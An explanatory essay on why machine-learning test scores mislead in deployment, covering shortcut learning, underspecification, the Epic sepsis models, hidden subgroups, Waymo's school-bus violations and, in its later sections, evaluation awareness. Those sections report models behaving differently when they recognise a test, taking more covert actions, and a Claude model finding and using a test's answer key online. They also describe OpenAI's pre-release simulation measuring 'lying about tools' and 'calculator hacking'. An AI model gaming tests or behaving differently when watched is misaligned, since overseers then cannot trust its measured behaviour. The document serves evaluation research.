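In shortcut learning, a model relies on a feature that accompanies the right answer in its training data but not everywhere. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) cites a system that relied heavily on surgical ink to diagnose skin lesions. Doctors had drawn around the lesions they thought were cancerous, so the ink was a good guide to the diagnosis. But a system meant to help with that diagnosis would see the skin before any doctor had marked it.

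An ordinary test cannot expose such a habit if its cases come from the same source as the training data, since the ink is on the test images too. The habit may even raise the test score. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) compares ordinary training with invariant risk minimisation, a method designed to find features whose relation to the answer stays the same across several sets of training data. The experiments used three datasets, each with three kinds of planted shortcut. On data like the training data, ordinary training scored higher in all nine combinations, by 2.2 to 11.7 percentage points. When the researchers reversed the shortcut so that it pointed to the wrong answer, ordinary training scored lower than invariant risk minimisation in all nine, by 6.9 to 58.1 points. A developer who chose the model with the better test score would have chosen the one that did worse after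 the reversal every time. Complete reversal is a harsher change than most systems will meet, though, and a shortcut that merely weakened would do less damage.

Training a model to avoid shortcuts can make it worse at ordinary cases. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025), researchers fine-tuned two models that answer questions about images, and varied how many of the training examples contained a misleading correlation. As that number rose, both models got better at handling kinds of misleading correlation they had not seen, but worse on ordinary images. They may have learned new shortcuts in place of the old ones.

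### Underspecification

A model can rely on a shortcut even when the shortcut doesn't raise its test score. If the ink and the look of the lesion would each give the right answer on every test image, a model that uses either will get a perfect score, and which kind of model the developer gets depends on chance in training. D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that score equally well on the test but differ in other ways.

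One of their examples has only two unknowns. Early in an epidemic, the number of infected people grows at a rate of

β − 1/*D*

where β is the rate at which an infected person passes on the disease and *D* is the number of days for which that person stays infectious. Early data reveal the difference but neither number. A β of 0.2 with a *D* of 10 gives growth of 0.1 a day, and so does a β of 0.6 with a *D* of 2. Both fit the early data equally well. In the standard model of an epidemic, the first pair leads to a peak with about 15 per cent of the population infected at once, and the second to a peak of about 1.5 per cent.

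A large neural network has millions or billions of values to set during training, so copies trained on the same data can end up different. To find out whether this matters in practice, D'Amour and colleagues trained the same model several times on the same data, changing only small details, usually the random seed that sets the starting values. After confirming that the copies had nearly the same test score, they ran stress tests, which use altered or unusual cases to probe a particular weakness. Fifty copies of an image classifier averaged 75.9 per cent on the ordinary test, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated images they averaged 19.7 per cent, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. The copies that did best on ordinary images did not reliably do best on damaged ones.

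The same thing happened with systems closer to high-stakes use. Ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease varied more in accuracy on images from a camera type absent from the training data than on the standard test. One hundred versions of BERT, an early language model, all scored between 83.4 and 84.4 per cent on an ordinary test of reasoning about pairs of sentences, but their scores varied much more on tests designed to catch shortcuts. The training of a model that predicts kidney injury from the records of 703,782 patients left unclear how much a given copy relied on the patient's physiology and how much it relied on when staff had ordered the blood tests.

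Some of this evidence is thin. Only 287 images came from the unfamiliar camera. A similar comparison across skin types found a difference beyond sampling noise for only one type, and D'Amour and colleagues describe that analysis as exploratory. The image and language results are much stronger, but they come from models that are small and old by current standards.

Later work has supported the main claim. In *Predicting is not Understanding*, Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022) searched for alternative models directly instead of relying on random seeds to produce them. They trained several models together and penalised any two that responded to the same features of an input. On a task of answering questions about pictures, three of the resulting models gave the same answers to most questions while relying on different parts of the image. Teney and colleagues conclude that a test on familiar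 data cannot show which model will perform best on unfamiliar data unless the developer adds a further assumption or knowledge of the task.

### When test accuracy does carry over

There is also a good deal of evidence that a model's accuracy under changed conditions can be predicted from its accuracy on the original test. Miller and colleagues evaluated more than 3,000 models, from simple statistical methods to large neural networks, on pairs of test sets. The first set in each pair resembled the training data, and the second contained different data, such as later satellite photographs or pictures from wildlife cameras in new places. Accuracy usually fell on the second set, but when they plotted the two accuracies against each other, on scales that stretched out the values near 0 and 100 per cent, the models lay close to a straight line. The line explained 98 per cent of the variation between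 models for satellite images and more than 99 per cent for new versions of a standard collection of small photographs. Changing a model's design, length of training or amount of data mostly moved it along the line rather than off it.

Miller and colleagues also report exceptions to this pattern, so a developer cannot always improve a system for unknown conditions simply by improving its ordinary test score. In the most worrying exception, they trained models to find tumour tissue in microscope images from several hospitals and tested them on images from another hospital, where the staining and imaging were different. Models that scored 95 per cent on images from the familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50 per cent, which is no better than guessing, to 95 per cent on images from the new one. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) describes conditions in which the relation reverses. If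 models memorise wrongly labelled training examples and the data also contain irrelevant features, the models with the highest ordinary accuracy can be the least accurate when conditions change.

Miller and D'Amour contradict each other less than they seem to. Miller's line runs through models of very different quality, and unsurprisingly, a good model usually beats a bad one in new conditions too. D'Amour compared models of equal quality, which is closer to the situation of a developer choosing among a few well-tuned candidates. The line does little to predict which of those candidates will do best in new conditions. A developer also needs labelled data from the new conditions to know whether such a line exists for a particular change, and with enough of that data could measure the model's accuracy directly.

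In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two families of open language models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, then tested them on seven other collections of sentence pairs. Models that did well on the familiar data tended to do well elsewhere. But the largest OPT model scored 96 per cent on familiar data, 86 per cent on one unfamiliar collection and just under 50 per cent on another, where guessing would give 50.

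They then controlled for accuracy on the familiar collection. At each point in training, they used it to predict the score on an unfamiliar collection and recorded how far the real score lay above or below the prediction. A model that beat its prediction on one collection did not consistently beat it on the others, which it should have done if robustness were a single quality. For the same two collections, these gaps could rise and fall together in one model and move in opposite directions in another. The study covers one task and models of up to 32 billion parameters, so it does not settle the matter for today's largest systems. But it undermines the common practice of calling a model robust after testing it on one shifted data set.

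### The first Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems, whose software holds the medical records of about half of patients in the United States, released a model in 2018 to give early warning of sepsis. It calculates a risk score from the patient's record every 15 minutes and alerts staff when the score passes a threshold. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

In 2021, Karandeep Singh, Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an external validation of Epic's sepsis model, meaning a test by people other than the developer on patients whose data wasn't used to develop it. They judged the model mainly by its AUC (area under the curve), the probability that it scores a randomly chosen patient with sepsis higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. The researchers found 0.63 on close to 40,000 hospital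 stays, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. The model raised an alert for nearly one patient in five, and only 12 per cent of those patients had sepsis during the rest of their stay.

Epic's sepsis model also missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* reports that 60 per cent of those patients still got antibiotics in time because doctors had noticed the sepsis themselves. That leaves roughly 680 patients who had neither an alert nor timely treatment. The model did identify 183 patients whom doctors had not treated in time, but it also raised a great many false alarms. Epic disputed the study, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*.

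Much of the drop from about 0.8 to 0.63 probably came from differences in what Epic and the Michigan team measured, rather than from distribution shift, in which a model trained in some hospitals fails in another. Epic had used billing codes to decide which patients had sepsis, and hospitals bill in different ways. It had also dated the onset of sepsis from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a clinical definition and left out scores from after the intervention. Singh said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that it used a definition of little value to hospitals or patients.

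The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a follow-up analysis of 77,000 adult patients at the same hospital. The AUC was 0.87 with scores from the whole hospital stay, 0.62 with only the scores from before a patient met the criteria for sepsis, and 0.53 with only those from before a doctor had ordered a blood culture, a test for infection. This fall is larger than the original gap, and shift between hospitals cannot explain it because the patients, hospital and model were the same in all three calculations. The model's inputs included signs that a doctor already suspected sepsis, such as orders for antibiotics, and much of its apparent accuracy probably came from this shortcut.

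Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024) reported similar results from two public emergency departments in Houston in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*. Over a six-hour window, the model's sensitivity was 14.7 per cent and the median warning time was zero minutes. They suspect that the difference in patient populations contributed, because most of their patients were Hispanic or Black and poorer than those in the population Epic had used. But their definition of sepsis also differed from Epic's, and the study cannot separate the two effects.

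*Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared the weeks before and after each hospital system's first COVID-19 case. The number of patients fell by 35 per cent, from 10,159 to 6,634, as hospitals cancelled planned operations, but alerts rose from 953 to 1,363 a day. The share of patients with an alert rose from 9 to 21 per cent. Michigan switched the alerts off in April 2020 after nurses complained. The study did not measure accuracy, and some of the extra alerts may have been correct because the remaining patients were sicker. However, even correct alerts would have pointed staff towards routines designed for bacterial sepsis.

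### The second version

Epic released a new sepsis model in 2022. It uses a different statistical method, based on a large set of decision trees, and each hospital can fine-tune it on its own past patients. By August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organisations still used the original. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) followed 227,091 patient visits in four health systems. To compare the health systems fairly, they set the alert threshold in each at the score that would catch 60 per cent of sepsis cases.

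| Health system | Visits with sepsis | Threshold | AUC | Specificity | Alerts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 14 | 0.82 | 83% | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 29 | 0.85 | 88% | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 37 | 0.90 | 94% | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 35 | 0.92 | 96% | 20% |

The new model did better than the original in every hospital, where the original's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. The new model also seems to depend much less on doctors' suspicions, since its AUC fell by just 0.01 to 0.03 when Wong and colleagues counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test.

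However, the thresholds differ by a factor of more than two. A hospital in Michigan that copied Emory's threshold of 37 would catch fewer than 60 per cent of its cases, and would not know unless it checked. Each hospital system had fine-tuned its own copy of the model, so some of the variation may come from the tuning rather than from differences between patients.

Prevalence alone does not explain the last column. Sepsis is rarest at MetroHealth, so by the arithmetic of the worked example its alerts should be the least reliable. Michigan's are less reliable because the model raises false alarms for 17 per cent of Michigan's patients without sepsis, against 4 per cent at MetroHealth. The mix of patients also differed between the hospitals. Wong and colleagues point out that 60 per cent of MetroHealth's cases began in the emergency department, compared with 39 per cent of Michigan's, and sepsis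 that develops later in a hospital stay is harder to predict.

The table also leaves out patients who developed sepsis in the first hour and before a blood count was available. The study excluded them because the model gives no usable score in that hour without a count. They made up 30 per cent of all sepsis cases in Michigan. If they are counted as missed, as a doctor would count them, the sensitivity there falls from 60 to about 42 per cent.

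An AUC of 0.82 to 0.92 depends heavily on what counts as one prediction. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, analysed 31,951 stays in three hospitals around Boston in two ways. The usual method counts each patient once, using the highest score in the eight hours before onset for patients who developed sepsis and the highest score of the whole stay for all others. This gave an AUC of 0.86. In the alternative, they measured every hour how well recent scores separated the patients who would develop sepsis in the next eight hours from those who would not, and averaged the results. This gave an AUC of 0.62, and the number of false alerts for each true one rose from 6 to 24.

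The data and the model were identical, so shift explains none of this difference. Tuttle and colleagues argue that the usual method overstates the model's performance because it uses the known time of sepsis onset to select which scores to count. It ignores false alarms early in the stay of a patient who becomes septic days later. Patients without sepsis also tended to leave within hours, so the model had little time to raise a false alarm. When the researchers simulated the common practice of muting alerts for eight hours after each alert, the AUC fell to 0.53, apparently because early false alarms muted later true ones.

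The figure of 0.62 is not settled either. Wong and colleagues also scored individual predictions and found AUCs of 0.75 to 0.85 for sepsis within 12 hours. One likely reason for the gap is that Tuttle and colleagues compared patients at the same hour of their stay, so the model's score did not benefit from the fact that sepsis mostly begins early. They also tested the general version, without local fine-tuning. Whichever per-prediction figure is more accurate, this type of measure better matches the problem facing a nurse who must decide whether to act on an alert.

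### What local validation and retuning achieve

Ostermayer and colleagues conclude that hospitals should test such models on their own patients, as do Wong and colleagues in their 2026 study. Local validation addresses the reweighting problem most directly, because it replaces *P* with a sample from *Q*. It is also practical for common outcomes. To measure a sensitivity of about 60 per cent to within 10 points, a hospital needs roughly 92 patients with sepsis, or 4,600 visits if 2 per cent of patients develop it. MetroHealth had that many visits in less than three weeks, but a hospital with 20 visits a day would need more than seven months. Running the model silently, as the Boston hospitals did, lets staff collect these data before any alert can influence treatment.

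With the results, a hospital can choose its own threshold. If only the prevalence has changed, it can also correct the model's probabilities without retraining. Let *a* be the old prevalence and *b* the new one. The odds that a patient has sepsis then change by the factor

[*b*/(1 − *b*)] / [*a*/(1 − *a*)]

For a fall from 7 to 2 per cent, the factor is 0.27, which reduces the chance that an alert is right from 47 per cent to 20 per cent, as in the worked example. The correction makes the probabilities accurate but does not change how the model ranks patients. If the model cannot tell which patients are at risk, a new threshold will not help it do so.

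Better ranking requires retraining on local or recent data, and evidence on how much this helps is patchy. Tuttle and colleagues cite a study in which a locally trained version of the new Epic model had an AUC of 0.89 per patient and 0.84 per prediction. Both figures are well above the 0.62 in their own study, but the cited study used a different hospital system. Wong and colleagues cannot tell how much fine-tuning contributed, because all four systems in their study had done it.

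*Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* measured how a sepsis model trained on intensive-care patients from 2008 to 2010 performed on patients from 2017 to 2019. Per 100 patients, of whom about 11 had sepsis, the model missed one more case and raised seven more false alarms than it had on patients from 2008 to 2010. A more elaborate method, which also learned from 1,500 unlabelled recent records, missed about as many cases as a model simply retrained on data up to 2016.

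Local validation is also only as reliable as the labels it uses. The 2026 multicentre study's definition of sepsis includes only patients who received cultures and antibiotics, so a patient with sepsis whom both the model and the doctors missed would count as a true negative. A good local average can hide poor performance in a subgroup, such as the patients over 69 in Boston, for whom the AUC was 0.75 rather than 0.86. The result also applies only to the months it covers, so a hospital that validated the first Epic model in January 2020 would have had to validate it again by April.

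## How test data misrepresent real use

Distribution shift makes a once-sound test misleading, but other tests are misleading from the start. Repeating one of these, or adding more cases of the same kind, only makes the wrong answer look more certain.

### Averages that hide subgroups

Suppose that one rare kind of case makes up 1 per cent of a system's work. The system fails on half of these cases and on 1 per cent of everything else. Its overall failure rate is

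0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0149

so its accuracy is 98.5 per cent. A random test of 1,000 cases will contain about ten of the rare kind, and the system will get about five of them wrong. Without the weakness it would score 99 per cent, but nobody is likely to notice the missing half point, since chance alone typically moves the score by 0.4 points from one test of this size to the next.

Even a tester who knew which ten cases to look at would learn little about the true failure rate. If five of the ten failed, the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from 19 to 81 per cent. Measuring the rate to within 10 percentage points takes about 96 rare cases, and a random sample would need about 9,600 cases to include that many. A tester could collect the 96 directly, but only if they already knew that this kind of case existed.

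In medicine, this problem is usually called hidden stratification, a name that comes from *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019). One of the paper's examples is a model that detects pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, in a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. A radiologist reviewing the model's mistakes noticed that many of the missed patients had no chest drain, the tube used to treat the condition. The researchers then labelled every pneumothorax in the test set as having a drain or not. The model's AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for patients with a drain and 0.77 for those without.

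Four in five of the pneumothorax images showed a drain, so the overall figure mostly described patients whom doctors were already treating. An untreated pneumothorax can kill. The drain is a shortcut, like the surgical ink around skin lesions, but in this case the ordinary test set did contain the images that exposed it. Those were the images without a drain, and nobody had marked them.

The same team examined a model that finds hip fractures, with an AUC of 0.994. It detected 98.1 per cent of 643 fractures, but only about 90 per cent of the 38 that a radiologist classed as subtle, so it missed about 12 fractures, including four of the subtle ones. Subtle fractures are presumably the ones a busy doctor would most like help with. Because the subtle group is small, its true miss rate could be as low as 3 per cent or as high as 25.

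Those models are old, but the arithmetic applies to any model, and finding the groups is still difficult. A specialist can list and label the important subgroups in advance, but this covers only the ones the specialist thinks of. An auditor can look for patterns in the errors, as the radiologist did, but may overlook a rare one. Software can cluster the test images by the model's internal activity and flag any cluster with many errors. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found that this worked well for the chest X-rays, where drains appeared in 17 per cent of the high-error cluster and 84 per cent of the low-error one. It failed on X-rays of arms and hands, where the clusters hardly differed in the features that mattered.

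*Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) gives one reason clustering can fail. Training encourages a network to ignore details that seem irrelevant to the answer, so the internal activity that the software sorts may lack the detail that defines a weak subgroup. Most medical studies instead divide their test data by recorded attributes such as age and sex. This cannot reveal a weakness tied to something no clinical record contains, such as a subtle difference in how a machine took the image. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) likewise warns that the failures that matter to doctors often don't match the categories available to developers.

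Breaking results down by recorded attributes can also miss the group on which a model does worse. In a study of mammograms, *Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep learning-based classification*, neither race nor breast density was significantly associated with missed abnormalities. Architectural distortion, a puckering of the tissue, did make a miss more likely, even after the researchers allowed for density, race and age, so an audit by race alone would not have found the problem. *Smart Lies and Sharp Eyes*, a review of AI in cancer pathology, recommends publishing the results for each subgroup with confidence intervals. The intervals matter because a figure like "90 per cent of subtle fractures" is imprecise when there were only 38 such fractures.

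### Waymo and school buses

Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving taxi company, has a far better crash record than human drivers, yet its cars have repeatedly driven past stopped school buses. By the end of June 2026, the cars had covered more than 270 million miles without a human driver. Waymo calculates that they were involved in 841 fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have been over the same distance, a reduction of 82 per cent. It calculates that they were involved in 55 fewer crashes with serious injuries, a reduction of 95 per cent, which implies about three such crashes where human drivers would have had 58.

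Waymo's figures have some independent support. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety studied about 50 million of the company's miles from 2021 to 2024, and TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports 1.28 crashes per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers. That average hides a worse result in Austin, the only one of the four cities where Waymo's rate was higher than the human one, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026). Even by mid-2026, Austin accounted for only 21 million of Waymo's miles, so its rate in the study is probably much less certain than the others.

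Austin is also where most of the reported school-bus violations took place. Texas law requires drivers to stop, and stay stopped, for a school bus that is flashing its red lights. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo submitted to the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, traces the fault to two pieces of software. Waymo's cars already had a feature that kept them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. The failure in this feature stayed latent until August 2025, when the company released an update that changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. After that, the software sometimes classed a car that had stopped for a school bus as being in the bus's way, and moved the car on while children might still be crossing.

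Waymo's monitoring picked up the first known case on 22 September, and police or schools issued 12 citations between then and mid-November. None of these events involved a collision, so crash statistics could not reveal the fault, however many miles they covered. Few miles of driving include a stopped school bus, and a sample from the summer holidays would include hardly any, even if it ran to millions of miles. Passing a stopped school bus also usually hurts nobody. By the reasoning behind the rule of three, 12 violations without a collision rule out only a collision risk above about 22 per cent per violation.

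Waymo finished updating all 3,067 affected vehicles on 17 November 2025. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the company believed they now performed better than human drivers around school buses. The Austin school district reported five more incidents that month, after Waymo had told it of software changes. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that on 9 November 2026 NHTSA opened an investigation of 2,895 vehicles to determine whether the fix had worked, because most of the violations had come after it. Schools have recorded 19 violations in Austin and six in Atlanta, including one in which a car paused and then drove on while a pupil was crossing.

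Waymo replies that it has had no school-bus citation since March 2026, according to *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026). That is encouraging, but schools were closed for part of that period, and unrecorded violations don't lead to citations. The comparison with human drivers is also hard to judge from a count of violations without knowing how many stopped school buses Waymo's cars met.

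At least one of the later incidents had a different cause. The National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes a car that stopped correctly for a bus in Austin on 12 January. The software then prompted a remote assistant to confirm whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past. A test of the driving software alone would not have included the assistant's mistake.

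### The wrong target

A test set can contain many examples of every kind of case and still compare the system's outputs with the wrong answers. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues described the best-known example in *Science* in 2019. US health systems were using a commercial program to choose patients for extra care, such as more appointments and help from specialist nurses. The aim was to find the sickest people, but the program predicted how much each patient's care would cost, on the plausible assumption that sicker people cost more.

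The program predicted costs about equally well for Black and White patients. But Black patients cost roughly $1,800 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, largely because they received less care. If one patient has five illnesses that cost $2,000 each to treat, and another has eight that cost $1,250 each, both cost $10,000, so a perfect forecast of cost would rank them equally. Predicting cost more accurately, or testing the program on more patients, would not help the second patient.

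Black patients at the score that led to automatic enrolment in the scheme had about 26 per cent more chronic illnesses than White patients with the same score. Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that Black patients would rise from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent of those enrolled if equally sick patients had equal access. They then worked with the program's maker on a version that predicted a mixture of health and cost, which reduced the disparity by 84 per cent.

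The test scores were correct for an insurer planning its budget, but became misleading when hospitals used the same number to decide who needed help. Epic's use of billing codes to define sepsis was a milder case of the same error. Better targets are not always available. Obermeyer's team counted illnesses from medical records, but people who seldom see a doctor receive fewer diagnoses, so the real gap may have been larger than the measured one.

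### The missing user

Many tests give a model a question directly and mark its reply, but in real use a person has to describe the problem and act on the answer. Andrew Bean and colleagues at the University of Oxford measured what such tests can miss in a randomised study published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026. They gave 1,298 people in the UK short medical scenarios written by doctors. Participants had to name a condition that might explain the symptoms and choose what to do, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance. Some used one of three chatbots, and a control group used whatever they would normally use.

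When the researchers put the scenarios directly to the chatbots, the chatbots named a relevant condition in 94.9 per cent of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3 per cent. Participants who used the chatbots named a relevant condition in less than 34.5 per cent of cases and chose the right course of action in less than 44.2 per cent, no better than the control group on either measure.

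The conversations suggest where the knowledge was lost. Participants often left out symptoms that the chatbot needed. The chatbot frequently mentioned a relevant condition alongside others, but the participant didn't pick it. Because such losses multiply, a service can perform poorly even when its model is nearly perfect. In a hypothetical case, if users gave enough detail 70 per cent of the time, the model then named the right condition 95 per cent of the time, and users recognised it half the time, they would end up with the right answer in only 33 per cent of cases (0.7 × 0.95 × 0.5).

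Bean and colleagues also replaced the participants with language models playing patients. These simulated patients did better than the real people and did not predict the real people's failures, so developers can't rely on them to fill the gap. The human participants worked from a script rather than from their own symptoms, and the chatbots (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+) date from 2024. Newer models may be better at asking for missing details, but only another trial with real users would show how much that helps, because the older models already scored well when tested without users.

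### When a model recognises a test

Test questions are often recognizable as tests. They may have one exact answer, an exam-like layout or a suspiciously neat scenario, and a language model can respond to these signs as it does to anything else in its input. If the model behaves differently when the signs are present, its score is a misleading guide to real use, whether or not the model is "aware" of being tested.

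Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues (2026), in *The Evaluation Differential*, put this into a simple formula. Let *T* be the rate of some behaviour when a task looks like a test, and *U* the rate when the same task looks like ordinary use. The evaluation differential is

*D* = *T* − *U*

Suppose a developer will accept a model that deceives users in up to 10 per cent of tasks of a certain kind, and the model does so in 5 per cent of them in the test. If *D* is −20 percentage points, the rate in use is 5 + 20 = 25 per cent, which is well over the limit even though the test rate was only half of it.

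An average score cannot reveal *D*. If half the tasks in a set look like tests and half look like ordinary use, a model that behaves well on all of the first half and none of the second scores 50 per cent. A model that behaves well on half the tasks of each kind gets the same score, although *D* is 100 points for the first model and zero for the second. A developer therefore has to report results for the two conditions separately, which requires producing tasks that the model treats as real.

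Several laboratories have found signs that models recognise when they are being tested. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite work in which Anthropic translated a model's internal activity into words. The activity was consistent with recognising a test in about 26 per cent of the problems in a standard coding test, compared with under 1 per cent of real conversations. In another case, Claude Opus 4.6 identified the web-research test it was taking, found the answer key online and used it, so its score on those questions no longer measured the kind of research the test was meant to assess.

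Recognising a test distorts a model's score only if the model then behaves differently. The best evidence that recognition can change behaviour comes from experiments by OpenAI and Apollo Research. The model took more covert actions when the researchers suppressed its reasoning about being tested, and fewer when they added such reasoning.

The evidence is more mixed for smaller open models. Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, asked 37 of them to tell test transcripts from real ones. Twenty-four did better than chance, and the best had an AUC of 0.71, compared with 0.82 for people. Much of this skill was sensitivity to layout. When prompts combined test-like or casual formats with test-like or real purposes, the best AUC was 0.62, and some of the models that had done well before did no better than chance.

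The same study added different framings to 200 harmful requests. Average compliance across 35 models fell from 18.0 per cent to 13.2 per cent when the prompt said that a grader would assess the answer, and to 12.2 per cent when it said that the situation was real. Either statement may have made the models more careful, so the result is better evidence that wording affects compliance than that these models behave better when they are being tested.

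Making tests more realistic helps up to a point. The UK AI Security Institute ran everyday programming tasks in a simulation that copied the tools and message patterns of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) asked several Claude models, including an early version of Opus 4.5, to identify the simulated session in pairs of simulated and real ones. The best model was right 62 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The models still recognised the scenarios that mattered most, in which they had an opportunity to sabotage safety research, because the task looked unusual. Souly and colleagues argue that the test can still be valid if the same task would make the models equally suspicious in real use. But this requires such tasks to occur in real use, and at present most of them probably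 don't.

### Simulating a release

A developer can test a new model on real conversations instead of writing realistic tests. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI does this. The researchers take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, cut each one off after a user message, and have the new model write the next reply. An automated audit searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking, and other language models, given fixed grading instructions, count how often each known kind occurs. After release, the researchers run the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compare the results with the earlier counts, which served as the forecast.

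The study covered about 1.3 million conversations with four models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, between August 2025 and March 2026. OpenAI removed identifying details and included only ChatGPT conversations from people who allow it to use their data to improve models. It left out business customers, programmers who connect to the models directly and any conversation with an attached file, so even this sample does not cover all real use.

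The usual alternative is a set of "challenging prompts", which OpenAI selects because they made earlier models misbehave. In 13 cases, a type of forbidden content became at least 1.5 times more or less common from one model to the next. The simulation predicted the direction of 12 of these changes (92 per cent), and the challenging prompts predicted seven (54 per cent). Three of the prompts' six misses concerned extremist material. No model had produced any in response to the prompts, so they could not show whether it had become more or less common. The two methods did about equally well on the 14 smaller changes, with eight and nine correct predictions.

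Simulated conversations also looked much less like tests than conventional tests did. When the researchers showed GPT-5.2 transcripts of its own conversations, it labelled 5.4 per cent of the real ones and 5.1 per cent of the simulated ones as tests. For six groups of conventional tests, the share was between 98.9 and 100 per cent. References to how it was being overseen appeared in GPT-5.2's private reasoning in 0.12 per cent of real conversations, 0.08 per cent of simulated ones and up to 76 per cent of the conventional tests. In this comparison, GPT-5.2 was continuing its own earlier conversations. A new model continuing an older model's conversations might be more likely to notice that the earlier replies were not its own.

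OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that its forecasts were off by a median factor of 1.5. If a behaviour occurs 10 times in 100,000 replies, a typical forecast would be about 7 or 15. A few errors were far larger, and the worst was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while presenting the action as a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4, but the actual rate was 35.2, or 21 times the forecast. The forecast implied that the problem would almost disappear, but it tripled.

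The researchers also compared the simulation with a simple forecast that every rate would stay the same as under the previous model. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was closer for 11 of 20 behaviours, but its average score, based on how probable the actual counts were under each forecast, was no better. The simulation was closer for eight of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and for three of the nine whose rates changed less.

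Williams and colleagues stress the large changes because those matter most for a decision about release. This is fair, but a developer learns which rates have changed a great deal only after the release. What the developer can see beforehand is where the simulation forecasts a large change. By the published figures, it did so for eight behaviours:

| Behaviour (OpenAI's labels), per 100,000 replies | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
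|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Confirmation hacking | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Evaluation awareness | 10.3 | 2.7 | 2.2 |
| Claims of real-world experience | 49.0 | 15.4 | 34.5 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The rate moved in the forecast direction for the first five and in the opposite direction for the last three. All three errors were falsely reassuring. The forecast for lying about tools was a success, since anyone who assumed unchanged rates would not have expected that rate to triple. To judge direction, the researchers compared a simulation of the new model with a simulation of the old one. This is more reliable than comparing a simulation with a real rate, because any error that affects both simulations equally cancels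 out.

Most of the large errors seem to have come from how the simulation generated replies. When the researchers had GPT-5.4 continue real GPT-5.4 conversations, which removed any difference in what users were asking, the biggest errors remained. The simulation had used different software from the live product, which the researchers have since corrected. They estimate that with a perfect imitation of the live system, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

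The team registered a set of forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4 came out, but replaced it on 20 April after improving the simulation. Nobody on the team had looked at the outcomes by then, so they could not have adjusted the forecasts to fit. But OpenAI's managers would have had only the March set when they decided on the release, and it did no better against the assumption of unchanged rates.

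The audit for new kinds of misbehaviour has had one success so far. A retrospective test on GPT-5.1, the model that introduced calculator hacking, showed that the audit would have caught the fault before release. But calculator hacking was fairly common, and OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure faults that occur in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. Finding those requires either far more conversations or the reweighting methods that Angell and others have developed.

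Agents are harder to simulate than chatbots, because a long task may involve hundreds of actions on files and websites that have since changed. Letting an untested model act on live systems could also cause the harm the test is meant to predict. OpenAI therefore simulated its own staff's programming sessions by having a second language model imitate the tools' responses. It then tested whether another model could tell the simulated sessions from the real ones. At first, that model mistook the simulated session for the real one only 11.6 per cent of the time. This rose to 49.5 per cent, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing, once the imitating model had the original session, a copy of the code from that date, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to the network.

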